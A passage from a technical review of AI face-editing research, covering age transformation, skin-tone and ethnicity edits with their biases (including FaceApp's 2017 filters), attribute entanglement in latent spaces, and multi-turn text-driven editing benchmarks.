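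Qi and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind, on 12 celebrities. Their system, MyTimeMachine, takes SAM's code for the target age and adds a correction from a small network trained on about 50 dated photographs of the person. The network is trained to increase the result's similarity to the best-matching photograph taken within three years of the target age. The test measures similarity in the same way, but against photographs kept out of training.

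| System | Age error, from 70 to younger | Similarity to real photographs | Age error, from 40 to older | Similarity to real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSP | 11.0 | 0.39 | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| SAM | 8.1 | 0.49 | 6.9 | 0.54 |
| AgeTransGAN | 11.1 | 0.53 | 8.5 | 0.61 |
| FADING | 8.9 | 0.60 | 7.6 | 0.62 |
| FADING, fine-tuned on the person | 23.0 | 0.64 | 20.2 | 0.72 |
| MyTimeMachine | 7.8 | 0.67 | 6.3 | 0.70 |

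The first four systems work from one photograph and fill in the rest from the average. Given a picture of Al Pacino at 68, such systems produced a realistic man of 30 who didn't look like Pacino at that age. Personal photographs helped considerably. When MyTimeMachine made faces younger, its similarity score rose to 0.58 with ten of them and 0.67 with fifty, but a hundred brought no further gain.

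Even on this test, a method can score well without producing the requested age. The fine-tuned version of FADING beat MyTimeMachine on similarity when ageing from 40, but it missed the requested age by 20 years because it kept reproducing the person at the ages in its training photographs. People resemble themselves at other ages, so a similarity score means little without the age error.

MyTimeMachine's own scores may also be inflated, because ArcFace scored its outputs in both training and testing. The user study is better evidence. Participants saw real photographs from around the target age and preferred MyTimeMachine to SAM, AgeTransGAN and FADING. Tests on five non-celebrities, using photographs from their YouTube videos, gave the same ranking by similarity. These figures don't show how close 0.67 is to perfect, because even two real photographs of one person at the same age wouldn't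 score 1.

### Film and missing persons

Film de-ageing needs to be accurate because the audience remembers how the actor looked when younger. *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008) and *The Irishman* both changed their actors' ages digitally, which has traditionally required costly manual effects. Film de-ageing also suits a system like MyTimeMachine, since it is easy to find pictures of a film star that span decades and have known dates.

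In video, the edit must also stay consistent from frame to frame. Ageing changes the outline of the face, so pasting a new face into each frame leaves visible seams. Qi and colleagues edit one frame in which the actor looks towards the camera, then use face-swapping software to transfer the result to the others. This took under five minutes per clip, compared with more than three hours for two methods that edit the video directly. In a study with 14 clips, 28 participants judged the result steadier over time than those two methods in 86% and 71% of their judgments. The comparison didn't include a studio's own effects.

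Conditions are much worse in the search for a missing person. No photographs exist from after the disappearance, and a small child's family has only a few years of earlier pictures, from the stage of life when faces change fastest. MyTimeMachine tested ageing from age 40 using photographs taken over twenty years, which is realistic for some missing adults but not for a child. An inaccurate picture can also lead people to overlook the missing person.

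Several candidate faces would convey the uncertainty better than one, provided they differed in more than their wrinkles. The picture matters less if a recognition system does the searching. FAM, a 2021 system designed to identify missing children, ages the face embedding directly and then draws a face from it. The most important test for this use is to age childhood photographs of people whose adult faces are known, then check whether the results help anyone pick those people out from strangers. Neither MyTimeMachine nor any of the four recent systems has been tested this way.

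## What happens when ethnicity is changed, on request or unasked?

An ethnicity edit can change only visible traits, such as skin tone, hair and the shape of the eyelids, nose and lips. A model's output for a word like "Asian" depends on the groups in its training data. The datasets that Khan and Fu compared share four groups (East Asian, South Asian, White and Black), which leave many people out. Indigenous peoples of the Americas don't fit any of the four, it is unclear where people from the Middle East and North Africa belong, and a person of mixed ancestry has to go into a single group. The groups also match geography poorly. Some people in Northeast India have features that are more common in East Asia, so annotators who judge by appearance may not label them South Asian. A model trained on those labels is unlikely to produce such a face when a user asks for "South Asian", even though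 it would be correct.

An alternative is to label individual traits. *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (2021) uses six: skin type on a six-step scale, eyelid type, nose shape, lip shape, hair type and hair colour. The options are still coarse (a nose is either "wide" or "narrow"), but an editor trained on such labels could change the eyelids without changing the skin.

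### Skin tone and perceived ethnicity

Changing someone's skin tone and changing their apparent ethnicity are different edits, because people and classifiers also respond to the shape of the features. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, investigated a commercial gender classifier that was right about 98.5% of light-skinned women but only 82.5% of dark-skinned women. To find out whether skin tone caused the gap, they had to change it and nothing else. Their 1,204 portraits showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness, not colour. Their simplest method therefore finds the most common brightness value among the skin pixels, the mode, and moves it by adding a constant:

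Y′ = Y + (new mode − old mode)

If the most common brightness value (the mode) rises from 90 to 150 on a scale of 0 to 255, every pixel gains 60. A highlight at 210 would reach 270, so the software cuts it off at 255 and some detail disappears. A second method, optimal transport, reshapes the whole distribution of brightness values to match a target. Its results looked more realistic but took up to a minute per picture.

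Lightening the skin of the 212 dark-skinned women hardly affected the classifier. Its score, which runs from 0 for female to 1 for male, changed by at most 0.1 for 87% of the women with the first method and 77% with the second. The first method corrected only five mistakes and the second nine. In a separate test with other classifiers, the gap persisted even with the hair cropped out. Further analysis pointed to the lips, eyes and cheeks, including make-up, all of which a skin-tone edit leaves unchanged.

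People who judge ethnicity directly also use several cues. In *Predominance of eyes and surface information for face race categorization*, Bülthoff, Jung and colleagues (2021) paired 3D scans of Asian and Caucasian faces, swapped one component at a time, and asked 48 people in Germany and 48 in South Korea to classify the resulting faces. When a face had the other group's eyes, 72% to 78% of judgments went to that group. With the other group's skin texture, 65% to 72% did. Swapping the nose had little effect, and about nine in ten judgments still matched the original face. The pictures were in greyscale, so the experiment didn't test skin colour.

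Viewers differ in how much they rely on skin tone and face shape when judging race. In *Skin and Bones*, Strom, Zebrowitz and colleagues (2012) asked White, Black and Korean participants how typical each face looked of its racial group. White participants responded more to facial measurements than to skin tone, while Black participants responded more to skin tone. An edit that convinces one audience may therefore look wrong to another.

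Even an edit to skin tone alone has to change other parts of the face, such as the lips. *Geometry-Aware Texture Generation for 3D Head Modeling with Artist-driven Control* (2025) describes a 3D head design tool that sets skin tone with a single number for melanin, the main skin pigment. In the paper's comparison, adjusting hue, saturation and brightness, a common method among artists, turned the lips greenish, while the melanin control gave them a colour that suited the new skin.

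### RaceGAN

*RaceGAN* (Pervin, Bebis and colleagues, 2025) converts faces between three categories: Asian, Black and White. It adds the style codes of StarGAN v2 to the original StarGAN. In the paper's tests, StarGAN v2 with reference photographs also copied the reference person's hairstyle and lost the original person's likeness, so RaceGAN makes its style codes from random noise instead. Training uses StarGAN's losses with the same weights, except that the step that converts the edited face back to its original category also receives a style code for that category.

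The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection of high-resolution portraits. The first experiments used only male faces with neutral expressions, by the paper's count 52 Asian, 231 Black and 288 White. The team kept 5% of the data for testing. If that share applies to the men alone, the test set had about 29 pictures, perhaps two or three of them showing Asian men.

The team describes White faces edited towards "Asian" as taking on a yellowish tone and puffier eyelids, and those edited towards "Black" as getting dark brown skin, fuller lips, and a prominent jaw and forehead. The model learned these differences from a few hundred men, and its classification loss rewards making them obvious, just as it can reward adding lipstick in an edit towards "female". The system handled Black-to-White edits fairly well but had difficulty producing Asian faces, possibly because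 it had so few to learn from.

Pervin and colleagues trained a race classifier on RaceGAN's own output, and it assigned the edited faces to the intended category with 89% to 98% accuracy, depending on the test. For the 98% result, both the training and the test pictures were edited faces. A high score therefore means that RaceGAN's three kinds of output differ consistently, which would also be true if every "Asian" face had the same colour cast. The team judged likeness by eye and reported no face-embedding similarity.

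### Altered faces for recognition systems

Face recognition systems make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others, partly because those groups are rare in the training data. In *Towards Inclusive Face Recognition Through Synthetic Ethnicity Alteration*, Chandaliya, Raja and colleagues (2024) explored whether edited photographs could make up for the shortage. They collected 15,000 images each of Asian, Black and Indian faces, leaving out White faces because existing collections already contain many. They used software to predict the ethnicity of people in photographs from older datasets, and gathered more pictures of Indian people from the web. They then trained three GANs (CycleGAN, StarGAN and FGAN, which was designed for racial edits) to convert faces from each group to the other two.

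To check the skin tone, they calculated the Individual Typology Angle from a patch of cheek:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is lightness from 0 to 100, and b* measures how yellow or blue the colour is. A cheek with L* = 60 and b* = 15 has an angle of 34°, which counts as intermediate. With the same b*, a cheek with L* = 45 has an angle of −18°, which counts as brown. StarGAN and FGAN produced skin tones similar to those of real faces in the target group, while CycleGAN deviated for Black faces. The test is weak for some edits because real Black faces ranged from intermediate to dark and Indian faces from tan to brown, so an unedited Indian face could pass as "Black" on this measure.

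The team also tested whether recognition systems still matched each altered face to the original person. The table gives the match rates for the Cos+ version of ElasticFace, one of the newer systems, at a threshold that allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons of different people.

| Edit | Real photographs, source group | CycleGAN | StarGAN | FGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian to Black | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.7% | 99.9% |
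| Asian to Indian | 100.0% | 99.7% | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Black to Asian | 99.9% | 97.0% | 88.6% | 99.9% |
| Black to Indian | 99.9% | 98.5% | 91.1% | 99.8% |
| Indian to Black | 99.9% | 98.6% | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| Indian to Asian | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.2% | 99.9% |

In the paper's discussion, the team names CycleGAN as the best at preserving identity, but FGAN does better in these figures. The results also depend on the threshold. When they allowed only one false match per 10,000, the rate for StarGAN's Asian-to-Black edits fell to 60%.

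FGAN's match rates are high, given that only 29% of faces still matched after GANalyzer's strongest White-to-Black edit. FGAN may have kept everything the recognition system relies on, or it may have changed the faces less. The results don't show which explanation is right, because apart from providing example pictures, the team measured only skin tone, image quality and likeness. They didn't check whether viewers or a classifier would place the altered faces in the new group. They also didn't train a recognition system on the altered faces, so the study doesn't show whether such data would reduce bias.

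### Changes that nobody requested

A general image editor can change a person's apparent ethnicity while following an unrelated instruction. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured these unrequested changes using 84 portraits from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, with one portrait for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. None of their 20 instructions mentions race, skin tone or gender. Ten request an occupation, such as senior executive, surgeon or cleaner. The other ten concern vulnerability, such as showing the person as a wheelchair user or thirty years older. Three editors with downloadable weights applied every instruction to every portrait, producing 5,040 images.

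Two models that can interpret images, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each edited image with its source on scales from 1 to 5. For skin tone, 3 meant no change and higher scores meant lighter skin. For race and gender, 1 meant no change, and a score of 3 or more counted as a change.

Skin became lighter in 62% to 71% of outputs, depending on the editor. This lightening occurred in 72% to 75% of outputs for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for White portraits. Race changed in 14% of outputs for Indian portraits and 1% for White portraits. The next table gives the race-change rates by editor.

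| Group in the source portrait | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| East Asian | 1.7% | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 3.8% | 15.8% | 15.1% |
| Latino | 11.7% | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| Black | 15.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 10.0% | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Indian | 14.2% | 8.8% | 18.5% |

When one editor portrayed a Black woman in her thirties as a chief executive, it also lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed her hair texture. An Indian man in his fifties, portrayed as a surgeon, was given lighter skin and a narrower nose. Step1X-Edit had the lowest overall rate of race change, at 8.0%, partly because it made little or no change in response to 21.6% of the requests, compared with 6.2% for FLUX.2-dev and 3.0% for Qwen-Image-Edit.

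Seo and colleagues interpret the pattern as a drift towards lighter or more White-looking faces when the instruction doesn't specify appearance, but they don't claim to know the cause. Such a drift would leave White people in the same category, so the 1% figure doesn't show that the editors preserve White people's features especially well.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

The study used only 12 portraits per racial group and ran each editor with one fixed random seed, so an unusual photograph could noticeably affect a group's result. The team describes the rates as diagnostic evidence, not as estimates for the whole population. The study also didn't include closed systems such as Nano Banana.

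The scoring method probably exaggerates the lightening. When the two judges differed by one point, the software averaged their scores and rounded up, so a split between no change (3) and slightly lighter skin (4) counted as lightening, while a split between slightly darker skin (2) and no change counted as no change. The judges also received the race label of each source portrait, which could have influenced their scores. These problems, or brighter lighting in the edited pictures, might explain why even White portraits so often counted as lightened. The gap of about 30 percentage points between White portraits and Black or Indian ones is better evidence than the overall rate, although very light skin also has less room to get lighter.

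Thirty people recruited online rated a sample of the same outputs, with three raters per image. On 500 of these images, the raters' average skin-tone scores for the three editors were 3.18 to 3.22, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 for the models. People saw a shift in the same direction but less than half as large. Their average race-change scores were close to the models'. Their scores also differed significantly between racial groups (p < 0.001). Seventeen of the raters were White, eight were Black and one was Asian. Strom and colleagues found differences between viewers, so another panel might have scored the changes differently.

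In a supplementary test of gender and occupation, Seo and colleagues adapted 50 sentences from WinoBias, a collection designed to test language models for gender bias, and applied each to images of a man and a woman matched by race and age band. FLUX.2-dev shifted gender presentation towards the stereotype for the occupation in 84% of cases and Qwen-Image-Edit in 86%. These rates are hard to interpret because 40 of the 50 sentences contain a pronoun such as "he" or "she" that matches the stereotype. An editor that makes the lawyer look male when the sentence contains "he" may just be following the text. The main experiment avoids this problem because its instructions don't mention gender.

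### Telling the editor what to keep

Seo and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't require retraining. Gemini describes the person's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features, and the software adds this description before the instruction. For one Black woman, the description began "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". It avoids words such as "Black" because a racial label could trigger a stereotype.

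With FLUX.2-dev, the reported race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian ones, 0.56 for East Asian ones and 0.06 for White ones. These reductions can't be right as reported. They average 0.87 across all seven groups, but the editor's average score started at 1.62 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62. The direction is more credible, since the human raters also saw less unwanted change with the descriptions. However, the descriptions also made the editor worse at carrying out the requested edit, lowering that score by 0.43 points.

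The people who benefit most are those whose faces the editor would otherwise change most, so they would have to write longer prompts to get what White users get by default. Seo and colleagues argue that developers should solve the problem instead. Some specialised systems already have safeguards. *MakeupMirror* (2026), which copies make-up from one face to another, estimates both people's skin tones on the ten-point Monk scale and weakens the transfer if the tones differ by four points or more. For ageing, *Diverse and Lifespan Facial Age Transformation Synthesis with Identity Variation Rationality Metric* (2024) adds a training loss that penalises the editor when a race classifier no longer assigns the face to its original category. This loss relies on the same coarse categories as before, and if the classifier mislabels the original photograph, training rewards the editor for keeping the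 face in the wrong group.

### FaceApp's filters

The public encountered both kinds of change in FaceApp in 2017. In April, users found that its "hot" filter, which was supposed to make them more attractive, lightened their skin. One reviewer quoted in BBC's *FaceApp sorry for 'racist' filter that lightens skin to make users 'hot'* (2017) wrote that it also removed a friend's glasses and made her unrecognisable. FaceApp's founder, Yaroslav Goncharov, apologised and blamed "training set bias", according to The Guardian's *FaceApp apologises for 'racist' filter that lightens users' skintone* (2017). This is plausible, since a network will learn to associate light skin with attractiveness if the training photographs of attractive people mostly show light-skinned faces, but Goncharov's statement gave no details about the photographs. The company renamed the filter "spark" to remove the positive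 connotation while it worked on a fix, but the filter still lightened skin.

On 9 August, the company released four filters that changed ethnicity on purpose, labelled "Black", "Asian", "Indian" and "Caucasian". Goncharov first defended them as "designed to be equal in all aspects" (PhillyVoice, *FaceApp pulls new ‘ethnicity filters’ amid backlash*, 2017). He pointed out that all four had the same icon and that the app shuffled their order for every photo (Daily Mail, *FaceApp removes 'Ethnicity Filters' after racism storm*, 2017). After widespread criticism, he promised to remove them within hours (Kilpatrick, *FaceApp Removes ‘Ethnicity Filters’ After User Backlash*, 2017). They were gone in less than a day. The company could remove them on its own servers without updating the app (ABC7 Chicago, *FaceApp removes 'ethnicity filters' after outrage*, 2017).

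Many users called the filters "digital blackface", comparing them to white people wearing make-up to appear Black. Rao (2017), in *FaceApp Learns Nothing from Past Mistakes*, also objected that the filters altered skin and features to make people look stereotypically Black, White or Asian. Goncharov's defence did not address either complaint, because equal icons and a random order prevent the app from favouring one group, but each filter still reduces a very large group to one typical appearance. Snapchat had already faced similar criticism in 2016 over a Bob Marley filter and one that turned users into caricatures of East Asians. Google had also removed an app called "Make Me Asian" from its store after weeks of protest, according to The Wrap's *Google Removes 'Make Me Asian' App Amid Protests Over Racism*.

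Removing the "Black" button was easy because it was a separate feature. Developers can't stop unrequested skin lightening that way, so they have to change the model or check its output.

### The case for such edits

Some research depends on these edits. To test whether skin tone caused a classifier's errors, Muthukumar and colleagues had to change it while keeping the rest of the face fixed. Bülthoff and colleagues swapped facial features and learned which ones people use to judge ethnicity. The second study also avoids much of the objection to FaceApp, because the people scanned had agreed to the publication of their images and nobody was using another group's appearance for entertainment. Consent is more doubtful for images gathered from the web, which make up part of the collection that Chandaliya and colleagues built.

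Artists have a different reason to want control over skin tone and features. They need heads that vary in both when they design characters for films or games. The melanin control described above meets part of that need without using a racial label. Because the characters are fictional, the edits don't misrepresent real people, though the designs can still be stereotypes.

*Reflections on Diversity* (Valergaki, Argyros and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest counterpart to FaceApp's filters, an educational installation called the Mirror of Diversity. A visitor sits in front of a screen and sees a moving 3D version of their face, which the software can change to a male or female face from Africa, Asia or Europe. The installation is meant to raise awareness of identity and promote inclusion in schools.

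To change the shape of a face, the software measures how far it deviates from the target group's average. If the largest deviation exceeds a set limit, the software shrinks all the deviations in proportion. With a limit of 2 standard deviations, a face that deviates by 4 and 2 on two measurements moves to 2 and 1. Visitors therefore keep some individuality but move towards the group's average. Those averages come from uneven data, as 82% of the people scanned for the face model were White, 9% Asian and 3% Black.

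A classifier identified the intended ethnicity in 58% of the installation's pictures, compared with 50% for filters from Snapchat and TikTok. Twenty people who compared videos gave the phone filters higher average ratings for realism and resemblance to the intended group. The installation did better on a few individual changes, such as the realism of the African female face.

The purpose and setting differ from FaceApp's, but the edit is much the same and could reinforce the same stereotypes. Valergaki and colleagues tested how the faces looked, not whether the experience changed anyone's attitude towards other groups, so the hoped-for educational benefit is unproven.

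## How are several edits combined in one image?

Suppose a user wants to edit the studio portrait of a black-haired woman of about thirty so that she looks older and has grey hair and glasses. The software can make all three changes at once by combining three labels, three latent directions or three phrases in one instruction. It can also make them one after another, which researchers call multi-turn editing. Old age, grey hair and glasses often occur together in photographs, so a model that changes one may also change the others.

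### Four ways to request three changes

A label-driven system such as STGAN receives all the changes in one difference vector. With CelebA's labels, the request looks like this:

| Black hair | Grey hair | Eyeglasses | Young | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The generator makes the changes in a single pass.

In a latent space, the software adds the three directions, each with its own strength:

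z′ = z + α₁ n_age + α₂ n_grey + α₃ n_glasses

It then generates one picture from the final code.

A text-driven editor can take several edits in one sentence, such as "make her older, with grey hair and glasses". However, raising the text scale to strengthen the ageing also strengthens the other two changes. Longer requests can also reduce the likeness, as in the FLUX.1 Kontext example with the red tablecloth, and they are harder to score. Nair and colleagues criticise an earlier test set because its captions often name several attributes together, which prevents researchers from checking each edit separately.

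In multi-turn editing, the editor applies each edit to the result of the previous one. For example, it first makes a woman older, then turns her hair grey, then adds glasses. The user can inspect each picture and repeat a step that failed.

| Method | Times the software redraws the face | Control over each change | Can the order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labels | Once | None with yes-or-no labels | No |
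| Sum of latent directions | Once | A separate strength for each | No |
| One long instruction | Once | Through wording | Perhaps, through word order |
| Multi-turn editing | Once per edit | By repeating or rewording a step | Yes |

### Why ageing can add glasses

Entanglement, the tendency of one attribute to change when a system edits another, usually begins in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of attributes correlate in the CelebA-HQ photographs and in faces generated by PGGAN, which had learned from them. The two sets of correlations were very close. The angles between PGGAN's semantic directions showed a similar pattern, as these figures from Shen and colleagues illustrate:

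| Pair of attributes | Correlation among generated faces | Cosine similarity of the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Smile and eyeglasses | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The two columns should match if each attribute's score grows in proportion to the code's distance from a plane, as InterFaceGAN assumes. Two attributes then have the scores λ₁(n₁·z) and λ₂(n₂·z). The numbers in a random code z are independent and have a variance of 1, so the scores have standard deviations λ₁ and λ₂ and a covariance of λ₁λ₂(n₁·n₂). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

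ρ = n₁ · n₂

In this model, two attributes are independent only if their directions are at right angles.

Adding directions also adds their side effects. By the figures in the table, moving the code one unit along the age direction and one along the glasses direction also moves it 0.49 + 0.52 = 1.01 units towards "male". The code moves 1.38 units towards "old" instead of the intended 1.

The cosine similarity between two edit directions is a single number, but each edit can affect the other attribute by a different amount. When Shen and colleagues made PGGAN's faces older, the eyeglasses score rose by only 0.08, but adding eyeglasses raised the age score by 0.19. One possible reason is that a face can look slightly older, while glasses are either present or absent, so a small shift in the eyeglasses direction rarely produces a pair.

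Entanglement also depends on the training data. Smiling and gender are uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ but correlated in FFHQ, so the same edit can have different side effects in two generators that share a design but were trained on different datasets.

### Projecting one direction out of another

Shen and colleagues reduce entanglement by removing from one direction the part that lies along another. To change attribute 1 without affecting attribute 2, they replace n₁ with

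n₁ − (n₁·n₂) n₂

They call this conditional manipulation. In a two-dimensional example, let the age direction be (0.8, 0.6) and the glasses direction (0, 1). Their product is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the calculation is

(0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0)

Rescaled to length 1, the new direction is (1, 0). Moving along it leaves the glasses score unchanged, but each unit step changes age only 0.8 times as much as a unit step along the original direction, so the user has to move 1.25 units to get the same age change.

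Someone who wants to edit both age and glasses needs to project each attribute out of the other's direction. Removing glasses from the age direction keeps ageing from adding glasses, but adding glasses would still make the woman look older. Removing age from the glasses direction gives (−0.6, 0.8) after rescaling. The table shows each movement's effect on the two scores, with λ = 1.

| Movement | Change in code | Age | Glasses |
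|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit along age | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 unit along glasses | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Both of these | (0.8, 1.6) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 unit along age without glasses | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 unit along glasses without age | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1.25 units along each projected direction | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The simple sum overshoots both targets by 60%, while the projected directions reach them exactly.

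A unit step along the projected direction keeps √(1 − c²) of the original effect, where c is the cosine similarity between the two original directions. For PGGAN's age and glasses directions, c = 0.38, so the step keeps about 92%. The loss grows as the directions overlap more, and making up for it with a longer step puts more of the likeness at risk.

To hold several attributes fixed, the software subtracts from the edit direction its projection onto the plane that their directions span. Subtracting the projections one by one would remove some of the overlap twice when the attributes are correlated, as age and gender are. Shen and colleagues used this method to add glasses while preserving age and gender. Based on the figures above, a unit step should still produce about 84% of the original glasses change. In one result, though, the hair blended into the background, which the researchers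 attribute to the link between hair and gender.

*An Assessment of GANs for Identity-related Applications* (2020) combined edits to produce pictures of invented people who would stay recognisable while their pose, smile and eyewear varied. The researchers generated ten pictures from each of 1,000 random codes by moving a random distance along each of the pose, smile and glasses directions. They used a version of the glasses direction that did not change gender.

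Projection can only remove overlap between edit directions, so it does little in StyleGAN's W space, where the directions are already almost perpendicular. The user also has to decide which correlations to remove. Someone who asks only for "older" may expect some grey hair, and removing it from the age direction could produce an old woman with implausibly black hair.

### Masks work best for local changes

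Masks like SDGAN's separate edits by restricting each one to its own part of the picture. In *CCR* (2022), Yang, Luan and colleagues give each attribute an attention mask. If z stands for the features of the current picture and t for features with the new style, the system combines them as

σ(m) · z + (1 − σ(m)) · t

The mask σ(m) has values between 0 and 1. Where it is close to 1, the existing features pass through, and where it is close to 0, the new style replaces them. The example pictures show the effect of each part when adding glasses to a face. Without either the mask or the module that prepares the new style, unrelated regions change and the glasses don't appear correctly. With the mask alone, the glasses appear but other regions become blurred. The complete system adds the glasses without changing the hair or the rest of the face.

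Yang and colleagues tested only hair colour, bangs and glasses, which each occupy a fairly definite area. In the running example, the masks for grey hair and glasses would hardly overlap, but an age mask would have to cover the skin, the hair and the area behind the lenses. Such a mask can protect the background but not much of the woman's face. It also makes some orders of editing more convenient than others. If the software ages the face first, it can then add glasses inside a small mask without changing the new wrinkles. If it adds the glasses first and protects them with a mask while ageing the face, the eyes behind the lenses will still look thirty years old.

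### How errors build up

If each edit succeeds with probability p and no edit affects another, the probability that k edits all succeed is pᵏ. For four edits that each succeed 90% of the time, this is

0.9⁴ = 0.656

All four edits therefore succeed together in only about 66% of cases. To raise this to 90%, each edit would have to succeed 97.4% of the time.

An advantage of multi-turn editing is that the user can repeat a single failed step. If the user recognises each failure and retries it once, with the same 90% chance of success, each edit succeeds 99% of the time and all four succeed 96% of the time. If one long instruction has a 66% chance of getting everything right, retrying the whole image once raises the chance only to 88%.

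In practice, edits affect one another. Ageing may already turn the hair grey, which makes the next step easier, or a later edit may undo an earlier one. Abdal and colleagues found that small entanglement errors accumulate over successive edits and that the face then loses its identity much more easily. They therefore tested StyleFlow mainly on sequences, which are a better test of an editor's quality than single edits. In a latent space, the errors accumulate in the code, whereas a text-driven editor starts each turn from the picture it last produced, so any damage to the face becomes part of the next input.

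### Six text-driven editors over four turns

In August 2026, Nair and colleagues published the first large study of multi-turn face editing with text-driven models. They compiled 169 attributes, from "crimson red hair" to "slouchy beanie hat", and used some of them to write 140 instructions, grouped into 35 sequences of four. Ten sequences edit hair, ten edit accessories, five edit head position and ten mix the three types. One mixed sequence adds spiked hair, then square glasses, then white hair, then a thin moustache.

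The team applied the sequences to 549 photographs from CelebA and 517 from CelebSET, a set of photographs of 80 celebrities, labeled by gender, skin tone and age. Using six editors, they produced about a million images. They ran SeedEdit 3.0 only on CelebSET because of its cost.

To measure the loss of likeness, they compared the face embedding after each edit with reference photographs of the same celebrity. If F₀ is the similarity before editing and F_k the similarity after edit k, the loss is

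Loss = ¼ Σ (F₀ − F_k) / F₀ × 100%

The formula averages the loss over the four steps, so it usually understates the loss at the end. For example, if the similarity starts at 0.96 and falls to 0.75, 0.70, 0.67 and 0.64, the formula gives a loss of 28%, but the loss in the final image is 33%.

The instruction-following score is the lower of two marks from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one for carrying out the edit and one for avoiding unwanted changes. The last three columns of the table are from CelebSET.

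| Editor | Likeness lost, CelebA | Likeness lost, CelebSET | Instruction score, hair (of 100) | Instruction score, mixed (of 100) | Over-edits per 100 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 29.9% | 22.3% | 85.9 | 73.0 | 19.3 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext Pro | 28.7% | 26.2% | 75.6 | 61.2 | 20.9 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | – | 28.2% | 82.1 | 68.9 | 17.8 |
| Bagel-Edit | 30.3% | 30.8% | 78.3 | 67.7 | 20.6 |
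| Qwen-Edit | 32.7% | 44.8% | 78.9 | 66.3 | 27.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 89.4% | 83.7% | 28.8 | 28.2 | 68.4 |

Most editors lost 22% to 33% of the similarity. FLUX.1-dev did far worse because it was designed mainly to generate pictures, and it often produced cartoonish results. For every editor, the largest drop came with the first edit, when a generated picture replaced the real photograph, and later drops were smaller. Nair and colleagues consider the models reliable for three or four edits but advise against longer sequences.

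Five of the six editors scored 11 to 14 points lower on mixed sequences than on hair. Mixing different types of edit may not have caused the difference, because the mixed instructions were also harder. Eleven of the 40 mixed instructions concern head position, on which most editors scored worst. Nine ask for a beard or moustache, compared with seven of the 40 hair instructions, and most editors were noticeably worse at facial hair than at hair edits in general.

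The study has other limits for someone planning the older, grey-haired portrait with glasses. It tested hair, accessories and head position, not age, gender or ethnicity. Many sequences also replace an earlier change instead of adding to it, such as one that gives the person four hair colours in a row. The scores therefore don't measure how often four requested traits all appear in the final picture. The team also didn't submit the four instructions as a single request, so the study can't show whether that works better than giving them one at a time.

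### Counting over-edits

Nair and colleagues record an editor's unwanted changes in an over-editing matrix, because a single score can't show which changes occurred. The matrix is a 35-by-35 table. Each row is a category the user asked for, such as "bob cut", and each column is a category that appeared without a request, such as "brown hair".

To fill in the matrix, Gemini describes every picture under eight headings: hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, moustache, beard, hat, glasses and head position. The software compares the descriptions before and after each edit. If a user asks for a bob cut and the hair also changes from black to brown, the software adds 1 to the cell in the "bob cut" row and "brown hair" column. A value of 645 in the "red hair" row and "stubble" column would mean that requests for red hair had added stubble 645 times.

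The editors made about 25 over-edits per 100 instructions, or one per sequence of four. FLUX.1-dev raises this average considerably. Without it, the average is about 17 on CelebA and 21 on CelebSET. The most common over-edits involved hair:

- A request for a bob cut also turned the hair brown with FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Edit on both datasets, and with FLUX.1 Kontext Pro on CelebSET.
- Bob cuts also came with straight hair.
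- Mutton chops, which are long side whiskers, often came with a handlebar moustache.

Nair and colleagues attribute these patterns to correlations in the training data, the same cause that Shen and colleagues identified in GANs. Nair's team suggests training on more varied examples, such as curly bob cuts.

All the editors made more over-edits on men than on women in most tests, and dark-skinned men usually had the highest rate. In the CelebSET hair test, the five editors other than FLUX.1-dev made 32 to 50 over-edits per 100 instructions on dark-skinned men, compared with 15 to 29 on the next most affected group. In Nano Banana's accessory edits, however, dark-skinned women had the highest rate, at 50. Over-edits were also more common on older faces. In the CelebA hair test, the same editors except SeedEdit made 20 to 30 per 100 instructions on older people and 13 to 23 on younger ones.

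The result for older faces has better support than the result for dark-skinned men, because CelebA provided photographs of 116 older people, while the CelebSET sample contained only 16 dark-skinned men. Part of the gap between men and women may come from the method, since two of the eight headings concern facial hair, which men are more likely to have. This wouldn't explain the difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned men.

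The counts also depend on Gemini's descriptions, which matched those of human annotators in 79.65% of 2,400 comparisons. Many of its mistakes must repeat from one picture to the next, because random errors at this rate would produce far more apparent over-edits than the study found. Still, Gemini almost always assigned a hair type where people saw neither straight nor curly hair, so the link between bob cuts and straight hair is less certain than the link between bob cuts and brown hair. The check used only three people from each combination of gender and skin tone, too few to tell whether Gemini makes more mistakes with some groups. The matrix also misses anything outside its 35 categories, such as the toothbrush Qwen-Edit often drew when asked for a "toothbrush mustache".

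### Does the order of edits matter?

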